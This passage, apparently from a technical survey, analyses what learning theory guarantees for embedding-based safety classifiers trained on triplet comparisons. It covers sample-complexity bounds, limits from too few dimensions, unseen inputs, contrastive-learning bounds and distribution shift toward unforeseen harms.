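1. Suppose an embedding satisfies $m$ triplets with margin $\alpha$. Pick a random direction and keep only each item's coordinate along it. The distance to the negative was longer than the distance to the positive, and it stays longer on the line with probability at least $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(1+\alpha)$, which is at least $\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{5}$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the probability is at least 63%. Some direction must do at least as well as the average, so some arrangement on a line gets at least a $\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{5}$ share of the triplets right.
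2. Embeddings on a line have a VC dimension of order $n$, which is too small to fit many random answers. For any set of $m\ge cn/\varepsilon^2$ triplets, where $c$ is a constant, there are answers for which no arrangement on a line gets more than a $\frac12+\varepsilon$ share right.
3. Choose $\varepsilon$ slightly smaller than $\alpha/5$. If embeddings with the margin could answer all $m$ triplets in every possible way, one of them would fit the answers from step 2. By step 1, some arrangement on a line would then get at least $\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{5}$ of them right, which step 2 rules out.

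The table gives the resulting orders of magnitude for $n=10{,}000$, $d=768$ and $\alpha=0.5$. It leaves out all constants and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so only the ratios between rows mean much.

| What the developer assumes | Order of triplets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every triplet needs an answer | $n^3/2$ | 500 billion |
| Some symmetric distance fits the answers | $n^2$ | 100 million |
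| An embedding in $d$ dimensions fits them | $nd$ | 7.7 million |
| An embedding fits them with margin $\alpha$ | $n/\alpha^2$ | 40,000 |
| Only membership of a group matters | $n$ | 10,000 |

If some embedding fits the answers and the error rate is 5%, dividing by $\varepsilon = 0.05$ raises 7.7 million to about 154 million and 40,000 to 800,000.

The saving depends heavily on the margin. Safe and unsafe texts can have very similar embeddings, as in Kadadekar's data. If two texts have similarities of 0.85 and 0.82 to an anchor, the second is only about 10% farther away, and $n/\alpha^2$ rises to about 1.1 million. At $\alpha=1/\sqrt{d}\approx 0.036$ it reaches 7.7 million, and the margin no longer helps. Arvanitakis and colleagues prove the matching lower bound only for $\alpha$ of at least $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$.

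The guarantee applies only to triplets that have the margin, so a safety classifier can't rely on it for close calls, such as between stealing a car in a video game and stealing one in real life. The learner may also have to output a rule for answering triplets that isn't an embedding. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs an embedding, so it may be unable to use such a rule.

Experiments support the claim about dimension. Arvanitakis and colleagues fitted embeddings of 16, 64 and 256 dimensions to triplets with a margin of $\alpha=0.2$, some from artificial points and some from the features of 5,000 photographs. For a given number of items and triplets, the error on new triplets was nearly the same at all three dimensions. They discarded every triplet that lacked the margin from both the training and test data, so the experiments don't show how accurate the embeddings are on nearly tied comparisons.

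### Which comparisons to ask for

These bounds hold for triplets drawn at random from any distribution, but they limit only the average error over that distribution. Suppose that in 1% of the training triplets, annotators have to separate a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic. A learner with an error rate of 1% could get all of these wrong. If no triplet is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in training, a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the training distribution has an error rate of at most $C\varepsilon$ in use. For $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, this limit is 20%.

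A developer can instead fill the training set with hard negatives, which lie close to the anchor. The theorem allows this, but the low error rate then applies to the same hard mixture, and more triplets are needed because close negatives make $\alpha$ small. If the developer searches for negatives that the current encoder gets wrong, as Schroff and colleagues did with faces, the triplets are no longer independent draws and the theorem doesn't apply. Experiments with real training sets are needed to show whether hard negatives help in practice.

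Some guarantees cover the items' positions as well as the predicted answers. The positions can be recovered only up to rotation, reflection, shifting and scaling, since none of these changes any comparison. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) covers triplets chosen uniformly at random, with noisy answers that are each more likely to be right than wrong. Recovering the distances exactly requires a known formula linking distances to the probability of each answer, and nobody has such a formula for judgements of harm.

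According to Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, about $dn\log n$ noisy triplets are enough to predict the rest when the items have positions in $d$ dimensions, or about 71 million in the running example. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017) requires only order $\gamma n\log n$, where $\gamma$ is the largest squared length of any vector. For embeddings of length 1, $\gamma=1$ and the figure is about 92,000. This lower figure is consistent with the 7 million free comparisons because the 2017 paper measures error with a loss that hardly penalises near-ties, while Alon and colleagues count every wrong answer in full.

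Another design picks a few landmark items and asks, for every item, which of each two landmarks is closer. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, proved that any embedding consistent with these answers approaches the true positions, provided that the landmarks gradually fill the region where the items lie. The number of landmarks can grow arbitrarily slowly, so the number of comparisons can be nearly proportional to the number of items, $n$. By contrast, Arias-Castro cites a counting argument by Jamieson and Nowak which shows that getting every comparison right takes at least order $n\log n$ comparisons.

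His theorem assumes noise-free answers and a small, fixed number of dimensions, and the second assumption rules out text embeddings. With $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, the largest gap between the items and the region they should fill shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. Halving this limit takes $2^d$ times as many items, and for 768 dimensions $2^d$ has 232 digits.

*Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) turns the idea into an algorithm that tolerates noise. The algorithm picks landmarks at random, ranks the other items by their distance from each landmark, and rebuilds the positions from the rankings. Vankadara and colleagues describe it as using about $d$ landmarks and $dn\log n$ comparisons, but the guarantee that Alon and colleagues quote for it requires on the order of $d^8 n\log n$ comparisons. For 768 dimensions, $d^8$ alone is about $10^{23}$, far more than the number of triplets that exist.

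For the same annotation budget, landmarks can also do worse than random triplets. In simulations with 100 items, Haghiri and colleagues found that an embedding fitted to random triplets predicted the remaining answers better, except when there were so few triplets that both designs did little better than guessing. They also compared asking new questions with asking the same questions three or five times and taking a majority vote. New questions gave better predictions when triplets were scarce for the number of items. Repetition helped slightly when triplets were plentiful and the noise was moderate. Safety datasets have few triplets for their number of items, so an annotation budget is probably better spent on new comparisons, though these simulations used only three dimensions.

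A developer can also choose each question based on the previous answers. Alon and colleagues give the optimal number of such adaptive queries as order $n\log n$, but the two works they cite recover a tree that groups the items, not an embedding. Haghiri and colleagues note that without any geometry, sorting all the distances takes order $n^2\log n$ comparisons, even when the learner chooses them freely and every answer is correct. Adaptive questions therefore greatly reduce the number of comparisons only when the items have some structure.

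### Too few dimensions

The results so far favour fewer dimensions, but an embedding also needs enough of them to represent the correct order. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) shows how badly a smaller embedding can fail. For every $D\ge 240$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a set of triplets that some embedding in $D$ dimensions satisfies in full, while no embedding in $cD$ dimensions satisfies more than a $\frac12+\varepsilon$ share of them. The constant $c$ is below 1 and shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For comparison, placing the items at random on a line satisfies half of any set of triplets on average.

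The set consists of about $Dn/240$ triplets drawn at random, with each answer chosen by a coin flip. The triplets are so few compared with the $n^2/2$ distances that the answers almost never form a contradictory loop. They are also spread thinly enough over the items that an embedding in $D$ dimensions can satisfy all the answers. In $d$ dimensions, with $d$ far smaller than $D$, the VC dimension is of order $nd$, which is too small for so many random answers, so every embedding gets about half of them wrong.

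Judgements of harm need not behave like this. If the answers were coin flips, past answers would not help predict new ones, so even the $D$-dimensional embedding that fits every past answer would be right only half the time on new triplets. Annotators who judge harm apply shared reasons, which makes their answers predictable. If those reasons amount to sorting texts into categories, two dimensions are enough for any number of categories, because each category can have its own point on a circle, with every text closer to its own category than to any other.

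The theorem also requires $D$ to be small compared with $\sqrt{n}$. Since $D$ is at least 240, $n$ must be well above 57,600, so the theorem does not cover a store of 10,000 texts.

Accuracy falls more gradually when the correct answers reflect a real geometry. In one of the paper's experiments, the correct answers came from 1,000 random points on a sphere in up to 1,024 dimensions. An embedding with only 5% as many dimensions still got roughly 72% of the triplets right. Arvanitakis and colleagues also cite tests of six text encoders on 26 tasks, in which deleting a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%, and performance fell sharply only after about 90% were deleted.

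Search systems have a related limit. If the documents' embeddings lie on a line, no query can have the first and third documents as its two nearest, because the second is always closer than one of them. More dimensions allow more combinations, but never all combinations of a large collection. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) connects this limit to the sign-rank of a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, where an entry is +1 if the document is relevant to the query and −1 if it isn't. The sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which the dot products between query and document vectors can have these signs.

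Sign-rank can be large for arbitrary tables, but it is small when relevance is sparse or orderly. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) uses a 1985 result that bounds sign-rank by the number of times the sign changes along a row. If each query has at most $c$ relevant items, $2c+1$ dimensions are enough, so 50 relevant items need at most 101. If the items can be sorted so that each query's relevant ones form a single block, as with separate categories of harm, three dimensions are enough. The table for a classifier that serves many operators with unrelated policies is closer to an arbitrary one, because each policy can pick out a different combination of texts.

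### Finding the best embedding

Even with enough dimensions, a learner has to find a good embedding, and contradictory answers can make this intractable. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of triplets where some embedding satisfies nearly all of them from sets where no embedding satisfies much more than half. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee doing much better than a random embedding on every nearly consistent set, however many dimensions it uses.

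Their proof assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, then unproven, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to a certain kind of constraint problem. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explained that, if the conjecture held, one standard method would be the right tool for many different problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The hardness result therefore no longer depends on an open conjecture.

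The hard cases come from an ordering problem, where the task is to put points connected by arrows in a row so that as many arrows as possible point forward. The reduction to triplets adds one new item $S$ and replaces each arrow from $u$ to $v$ with the statement that $S$ is closer to $u$ than to $v$. If the points are then sorted by their distance from $S$ in an embedding, an arrow points forward exactly when the embedding gets its triplet right. An algorithm that did well on the triplets would therefore do well on the ordering problem, and earlier work had shown that this is hard under the conjecture.

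If the arrows form no loops, simple sorting finds a perfect order. The difficulty comes entirely from a small share of wrong answers placed where they cause the most trouble, and there is no evidence that annotators' mistakes fall there. Arvanitakis and colleagues note that popular methods usually reached a training error near zero in the experiments of Vankadara and colleagues. The hardness result is therefore a weak reason to expect training a safety classifier to fail.

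### A new input can go anywhere

A stronger limit applies to texts that appear in no training triplet. In the class that Alon and colleagues study, the vector of such a text is a free parameter, so no number of comparisons among other texts constrains it.

**Claim.** Suppose some embedding satisfies every training triplet, and let $w$ be an item that appears in none of them. Then for any two known items $a$ and $b$, there is an embedding that satisfies every training triplet and places $w$ closer to $a$ than to $b$, and another such embedding that places $w$ closer to $b$.

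**Proof.** Each training triplet constrains only the vectors of its own three items, so all the training answers stay correct wherever we place $f(w)$. If $f(a)\neq f(b)$, setting $f(w)=f(a)$ puts $w$ closer to $a$, and setting $f(w)=f(b)$ puts it closer to $b$. If $f(a)=f(b)$, first move $f(a)$ slightly. The training answers are finitely many strict inequalities that depend continuously on the vectors, so a small enough move keeps them all true. ∎

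The argument also works when $w$ isn't the anchor. If the comparison is whether $a$ is closer to $w$ or to $b$, setting $f(w)=f(a)$ makes $w$ closer, and setting $f(w)=-f(a)$ makes $b$ closer. If $f(b)$ equals $f(a)$ or $-f(a)$, it is first moved slightly to avoid a tie. Requiring a margin on the new comparison doesn't help when $w$ is the anchor, because $w$ then lies at distance zero from the item it should be closer to.

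For a nearest-neighbour classifier, a new text can therefore be placed at the same point as a stored harmful example or a stored harmless one, and both placements fit the training data perfectly. With $r$ new texts, all $2^r$ ways of labelling them fit. If a coin flip decides where each new text truly belongs, every learner's expected error rate on these texts is 50%, whether it was trained on a thousand triplets of old texts or all 500 billion.

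This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, which limit the average error. If a text appears in one triplet in a thousand, getting all of those triplets wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. If a rare kind of harm accounts for a similarly small share of the triplets, the error rate can be low even when every judgement about that harm is wrong.

The only way to place a new item in this class is to compare it with known ones. Arias-Castro does this by sorting the landmarks by their distance from each item that isn't a landmark. Sorting 100 landmarks takes about 525 answers about which of two is closer, since there are $100!\approx 2^{525}$ possible orders. Anyone who could give those answers could more easily say whether the text is harmful.

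A real encoder computes every text's vector with the same weights, so it can't place a new text arbitrarily. The $nd$ bound and Graf and colleagues' theorem about classes shrinking to points both leave out this restriction. Any guarantee for new inputs has to rely on it and on an assumption about how the new inputs relate to the old ones.

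## Guarantees for inputs not seen in training

The simplest guarantee for new inputs comes from counting the functions that a real encoder can compute. A network with $W$ parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most $2^{32W}$ different functions. Take $M$ independent triplets from some distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each of these functions has an error rate on the $M$ triplets that differs from its error rate on the whole distribution by at most

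$$\sqrt{\frac{32W\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}}$$

An encoder with 110 million parameters needs about 490 billion triplets to guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder with 768 outputs has only 769 parameters and needs about 3.4 million labelled texts for the same guarantee. Real networks generalise from far less data, so these figures are poor estimates of what training requires. The argument relies on new and old inputs coming from the same distribution.

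Most of the theory measures the size of a class of encoders by its Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the class's outputs can match random signs on the training inputs. If only the length of the vectors is restricted, an encoder can match the signs on each text separately, so the complexity grows in proportion to the number of training inputs, $M$. The bounds divide the complexity by $M$, so the result doesn't shrink as data is added. For more restricted classes, the complexity typically grows like $\sqrt M$, so the result does shrink with more data.

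### New inputs from the same classes

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed the framework that most later work builds on. It assumes that texts belong to latent classes, which are hidden groups such as malware requests or recipes. Class $c$ occurs with probability $\rho(c)$ and has its own distribution of texts. The anchor $x$ and the positive $x^+$ are drawn independently from one class, and the negative $x^-$ is drawn at random from all the data. After training, the encoder is tested on separating two of these same classes with the prototype rule, using the true class averages $\mu_c$.

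Both stages use the same loss, for example $\ell(v)=\max(0,1-v)$:

$$L_{\text{con}}(f)=\mathbb E\,\ell\bigl(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\bigr),\qquad L_{\text{proto}}(f)=\mathbb E\,\ell\bigl(f(x)\cdot(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\bigr)$$

$L_{\text{proto}}$ averages over pairs of different classes. Since $\ell(v)$ is at least 1 whenever the classifier picks the wrong class, $L_{\text{proto}}$ is never below the error rate. Let $\kappa=\sum_c\rho(c)^2$ be the probability that two random texts share a class. Then

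$$L_{\text{proto}}(f)\le\frac{L_{\text{con}}(f)-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

The proof is short:

1. In the contrastive loss, replace the positive and the negative with the averages of their classes. Because $\ell$ is convex, replacing a random quantity with its average can't raise the expected loss.
2. With probability $\kappa$ the two classes are the same. Their averages then cancel, and the loss is $\ell(0)=1$.
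3. So $L_{\text{con}}$ is at least $\kappa+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{proto}}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

With a finite training set, the bound gains a sampling term that depends on the Rademacher complexity and shrinks as the number of triplets grows.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so $\kappa=0.1$, and the contrastive loss on new data is 0.3. The prototype rule then misclassifies at most 22% of new texts, averaged over the 45 pairs of classes. That average still allows the rule to fail completely on ten pairs, so it could confuse poison requests with all nine other classes.

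Negatives from the anchor's own class push texts of the same class apart and keep the contrastive loss from falling below $\kappa$, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes. Arora and colleagues bound this effect by $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ times a measure of how widely each class is spread. The factor is 1 for two equally common classes and 0.11 for ten. With ten classes and 20 negatives per anchor, the chance that at least one negative shares the anchor's class is 88%. The theory therefore predicts that adding negatives beyond some point can do harm, but *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that larger numbers often help in practice. A developer who has harm labels can avoid the problem by taking negatives only from the other class.

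The assumption of independent positives is harder to satisfy. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) points out that two altered copies of one car photograph are not independent draws from the class "car", though they may be nearly independent draws from a narrower class, such as one type of car. Qiu and Li pair any two harmful texts, which fits the assumption with just two classes. Pham and colleagues pair versions of the same safety case, so the assumption could hold only if each case is its own class. The theorem would then cover new versions of known cases but not new cases.

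### From low loss to a correct ranking

The framework of Arora and colleagues bounds classification loss. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds ranking performance, measured as the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative for the same anchor. This probability is an AUC averaged over anchors. If the anchor is a stored harmful text, it is the AUC of scoring new texts by their similarity to that text.

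For a similarity score $s$ and temperature $\tau$, their loss is

$$L(s)=\mathbb E_{x,\,x^+}\;\tau\log\,\mathbb E_{x^-}\exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,x^-)-s(x,x^+)}{\tau}\right)$$

They prove that a score minimises this loss exactly when it has the form

$$s(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p^-(y\mid x)}+g(x)$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions of the anchor's positives and negatives. Such a score sorts texts by how much more common they are among positives than among negatives, and no other order gives a higher AUC. The function $g$ can be anything, so the loss doesn't put different anchors on a common scale, and a shared threshold doesn't follow.

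A score that is only close to the minimum also ranks well:

$$\text{AUC}^*-\text{AUC}(s)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,(L(s)-L^*)}{\tau}}$$

Here $\text{AUC}^*$ and $L^*$ are the best values that any function could reach. With $\tau=0.1$, an excess loss of 0.001 guarantees an AUC within 0.14 of $\text{AUC}^*$, and getting within 0.05 requires an excess of 0.000125. The theorem holds for any distributions of positives and negatives, as long as new inputs come from the same ones. It is hard to use as a certificate because $L^*$ depends on how much the positives and negatives overlap, which nobody knows for real texts. The training loss, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show how close it is to $L^*$.

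Li and colleagues also bound the gap between training loss and true loss. With $n$ anchors and $m$ separate negatives for each, the bound is of order $1/m+1/\sqrt n$. If all anchors share one set of negatives, it is of order $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$. Earlier bounds grew with $m$, which made it hard to explain the success of CLIP, an image–text model trained with 32,768 negatives. Adding negatives lowers the new bounds until the term in $n$ dominates, after which only adding anchors lowers them much further.

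However, the constants are enormous. The $1/m$ term includes a factor of $e^{8B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the largest possible score. For cosine similarity and $\tau=0.1$, this factor is $e^{80}$, or about $5.5\times10^{34}$. The proof also assumes a plain feed-forward network with bounded weights, whereas text encoders are transformers. The theorem therefore explains a trend but does not provide a guarantee for any particular safety classifier.

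### Many classes of unequal size

Both sampling bounds assume independent draws, but developers usually build many tuples (an anchor with its positive and negatives) from one pool of labelled texts. In earlier work on this practice, the number of labelled texts needed grew as $1/\rho_{\min}$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest class. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, show that it need only grow with the number of classes or the number of negatives per anchor, whichever is larger. With 100 classes, 20 negatives and a rarest class that makes up one text in 10,000, the number needed falls from order 10,000 to order 100, before constants and the complexity of the encoder. This result requires that no class make up more than half of the data, which rules out a two-class safety dataset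 unless it is balanced. When every class is rare, a different way of estimating the loss lowers the number needed to the order of the number of negatives.

Rare classes need not loosen this bound much because it concerns the average loss, to which they contribute almost nothing. That makes the bound less useful for safety, where a rare class may matter most. A bound on the balanced error, which gives every class equal weight, has to loosen again when classes are rare. The one proved in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grows without limit as the rarest class becomes rarer.

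### When a low contrastive loss is not enough

Suppose an encoder maps two harmful texts to $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and two harmless ones to $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each text's positive in training is a paraphrase that the encoder maps to the same point. Every text then has similarity 1 to its positive and at most 0 to the other texts, so the encoder ranks every training comparison correctly. But both class averages are at the origin, so the prototype rule gives every text the same score, and no straight line separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones.

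Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen at nearly the lowest possible contrastive loss. With enough dimensions, there are encoders within any chosen distance of the minimum whose class averages are all zero. They trace the failure to what they call internal discrepancy:

$$\text{Disc}(f)=\mathbb E_x\,\bigl\|\text{average embedding of } x\text{'s positives}-\text{average embedding of } x\text{'s class}\bigr\|$$

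In the example, the internal discrepancy is 1 because each text's positives lie at distance 1 from the class average. The prototype rule's classification loss is the contrastive loss computed with class averages. If the contrastive loss is convex and changes by at most $\eta$ per unit of movement in the positive's embedding, this classification loss is at most $L_{\text{con}}(f)+\eta\,\text{Disc}(f)$. When positives are drawn independently from the whole class, the discrepancy is zero, so the contrastive loss alone bounds the classification loss.

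Whether a low loss implies good harm classification therefore depends on which texts are paired as positives. If training pairs any two texts with the same harm label, the discrepancy is zero, and a low loss on new data implies good classification of that data. Pham and colleagues pair only versions of the same case, which can produce a low loss even when harmful cases are scattered among harmless ones. A developer using this method has to check the spread of each class separately, using harm labels. The theorem also assumes that every text has one true label, so it doesn't cover ambiguous questions that both a parent and a poisoner might ask.

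The encoder's architecture matters too. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, found on images and text that encoders with the same training pairs and the same contrastive loss could perform very differently on later tasks. They prove that guarantees which ignore the type of encoder and the training algorithm can be vacuous. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. So the restriction on the encoder that makes a guarantee possible also determines which groupings it learns, and these may not include the division between harmful and harmless inputs.

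### Classifiers learned directly from triplets

A developer can also train a classifier on triplet answers without first learning a distance. Cui, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Classification from Triplet Comparison Data*, do this without labels. An annotator sees three random texts and says whether the first is more like the second or the third. Cui and colleagues assume that each text has a hidden label and that the annotator chooses the third text only if it shares the first text's label and the second text doesn't.

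Suppose 30% of texts are harmful. Annotators then choose the third text in 21% of triplets, and in 70% of those triplets the rejected second text is harmful. Because the proportion of harmful texts is known and differs between the rejected texts and texts in general, one can work out the average loss on harmful texts and on harmless ones, and so train any kind of classifier. The finished classifier takes a single new text and needs no comparisons.

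The trained classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier in the chosen class by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ triplets. This excess is also multiplied by a factor that depends on the share of texts that are harmful. The factor is about 2 at 30%, about 8 at 45%, and infinite at 50%, where the two samples have the same mixture of harmful and harmless texts. The developer can estimate the shares from the annotators' answers, but has to know whether harmful or harmless texts are more common. The assumption about annotators is the weak point for safety, because if they judge by topic even part of the time, the mixtures are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

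*Boosting for Comparison-Based Learning* (Perrot and von Luxburg, 2018) handles items that have no usable content. Its method, TripletBoost, needs labels for the training items. Each weak classifier predicts a new item's label from which of two known items it is closer to, and boosting combines these predictions in a weighted vote. The error rate on new items is at most the share of training items whose margin in the vote is below $\theta$, plus a term of order $1/(\theta\sqrt n)$ up to logarithms, where $n$ is the number of training items.

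TripletBoost needs new comparisons for every new item, and a weak classifier abstains when its comparison is missing. If each comparison is available with probability 1% and the vote combines 100 weak classifiers, all of them abstain on $0.99^{100}\approx37\%$ of new items. A guardrail has to classify messages faster than people can compare them with known ones, so Cui and colleagues' method is more practical.

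### When later inputs come from a different distribution

All the guarantees so far assume that new inputs follow the training distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replace that assumption with a measure of how far the two distributions differ. For any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$, with training distribution $S$ and later distribution $T$,

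$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

$\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the training distribution, which the developer can estimate from held-back examples. The divergence term, $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, is the largest difference between $S$ and $T$ in how often a pair of classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on $S$ and $T$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

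The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On later inputs, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at most the divergence term. On training inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

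The two linear classifiers from the two-dimensional worked example show how large the divergence can be. Both labelled every training text correctly, but only one labelled the new text at $(-0.6,0.8)$ as harmful. If all later inputs are like that text, the classifiers agree on every training input and disagree on every later one, so the divergence term is 1. The training error is 0, and $\lambda$ is also 0 because one classifier labels both training and later inputs correctly. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 100% on later inputs, which is the other classifier's actual error rate.

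The theorem's main attraction is that a developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs. Training a classifier to tell training inputs from later ones gives a simpler version of the divergence. If the best such classifier is wrong on 10% of each group, the divergence term for linear classifiers is at least 0.8. Chat logs from two companies may be that easy to tell apart by length or layout alone, so the bound can be useless even when the safety classifier would do well. The estimate also needs a lot of data. For linear classifiers on 768-dimensional embeddings, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is still 0.6 with a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

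Unlabelled inputs give no information about $\lambda$. If a new operator's policy reverses the labels of 10% of inputs but the inputs themselves stay the same, every classifier has a combined error of at least 10%. Labelled later examples reduce the effect of both $\lambda$ and the divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. Ben-David and colleagues show that when training gives the later examples weight $\alpha$ and the old examples weight $1-\alpha$, the penalty for the shift falls to $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda)$.

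When labels don't change, a simpler bound applies, the counterpart for single inputs of the $C\varepsilon$ limit for triplets. Let the density ratio $r(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ be how many times more common an input is later than in training. As *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) explains, weighting each training loss by $r(x)$ gives the loss on the later distribution. If $r(x)$ never exceeds $B$, then

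$$\varepsilon_T(h)=\mathbb E_{x\sim S}\bigl[r(x)\,\mathbf 1\{h\text{ is wrong on }x\}\bigr]\le B\,\varepsilon_S(h)$$

Suppose scam requests make up 2% of training inputs and 30% of later ones, while the mix within scams and within everything else stays the same. Then $B=15$, and a classifier that is wrong on 1% of training inputs is wrong on at most 15% of later ones. The error rate reaches 15% if the classifier is wrong on half of the scams and right on everything else.

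The same reasoning applies to ranking. A ranking error involves one harmful and one harmless input, so if their ratios are at most $B_h$ and $B_b$ respectively, $1-\text{AUC}$ grows by a factor of at most $B_hB_b$. If scams rise from 10% to 50% of harmful inputs and the harmless inputs stay the same, an AUC of 0.98 can fall to 0.90 but no lower.

A developer who knows the density ratio can also reweight the training data, but estimating it is risky. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* cites evidence that reweighting can have high variance and depend heavily on the estimation method, even for seemingly minor shifts.

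### Kinds of harm absent from training

If no training input involves stalking and some later inputs do, the density ratio for those inputs is a positive number divided by zero, so $B$ is infinite, even if only one later input in a million involves stalking. Reweighting can't help, because there are no training inputs about stalking to weight. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* defines sample bias as the case in which the training inputs cover part of the later distribution and the labels are the same in both. This definition allows for later inputs that had no chance of entering the training set, and the training data can't represent those inputs.

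The developer can still bound the overall error rate by counting every stalking request as an error, but this does not bound the miss rate for stalking requests.

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, extend the framework of Arora and colleagues to classes that shift and to classes that are new. When a class average moves by at most $\epsilon$ and embeddings have length at most $R$, the shift changes the loss by at most $2R\epsilon$. Their theorem subtracts this penalty, which would make the guarantee better as the shift grows. The correct sign is plus:

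$$L_{\text{proto}}\le\frac{L_{\text{con}}-\kappa}{1-\kappa}+2R\epsilon$$

Even with the right sign, the loss on the left is computed with shifted prototypes but on inputs from the old classes. To cover the new inputs, we have to limit how far the embeddings of individual texts move, as well as their averages. If we match the old and new texts of each class so that their embeddings are on average at most $w$ apart, the class averages also move by at most $w$, and the total penalty is at most $4Rw$. With embeddings of length 1, an average movement of 0.05 adds at most 0.2 to the loss.

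For a new class, Alvandi and Rezaei measure the distance from the average of its embeddings to the convex hull of the old class averages, which is the set of all weighted averages of them. They state without proof that the penalty grows with this distance. But the classifier can fail completely even when the distance is zero. In the worked example, the harmful average was $(0.9,0.3)$ and the harmless one was $(0,1)$. A new kind of harm centred at $(0.09,0.93)$ lies on the line between them, so its distance from the hull is zero, but it is very close to the harmless average.

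This setting also differs from an unforeseen harm because the classifier in the theorem uses the new class's average as a prototype, so someone must already have collected examples of the new harm. A guardrail that receives its first stalking request has only the old prototypes.

The experiments test shifts in the inputs, but not new classes. Alvandi and Rezaei trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Accuracy generally fell more when the class averages moved further. They also tested photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With two classes at a time, the prototype rule scored 79.0% on photographs, where the shift was smallest, and 65.9% on sketches, where it was largest. The pattern was less regular with all seven classes. A trained linear classifier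 scored 31.3% on photographs and 50.0% on cartoons, although the cartoons had shifted further.

Most of the quantities in these bounds become measurable only after the new harm appears:

| Quantity | When a developer can measure it |
|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, error rate and spread of known classes | Before the new harm appears |
| Divergence and density ratio | Once enough later inputs have arrived, without labels |
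| Lowest joint error $\lambda$ | Once people have labelled examples of the new harm |
| Movement of class averages, distance from the hull | Once people have identified examples of the new harm |

Before an unforeseen harm appears, a developer can leave one known kind of harm out of training and measure all four rows for it. The results carry over to the unforeseen harm only if it resembles the one the developer left out.

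### The argument from low training loss

Someone who argues that a classifier ranks new harms correctly because its training loss is low needs six premises:

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. The loss on the training comparisons is low. | Direct measurement |
| 2. The loss is also low on new comparisons from the same distribution. | The sampling bounds of Arora and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Nong and Ledent, for restricted encoders |
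| 3. An encoder with a low loss on new comparisons separates or ranks the classes correctly. | Arora and colleagues for independent positives, Wang and colleagues for low internal discrepancy, and Li and colleagues for a loss close to the best possible one, all on average |
| 4. The training comparisons are about harm and not topic. | No theorem; Cui and colleagues assume it |
| 5. The new harm is close enough to the training data. | No theorem; the bounds for shifted distributions say what follows if it is |
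| 6. One classifier can be right about both old and new harms. | No theorem; Ben-David and colleagues include its failure as $\lambda$ |

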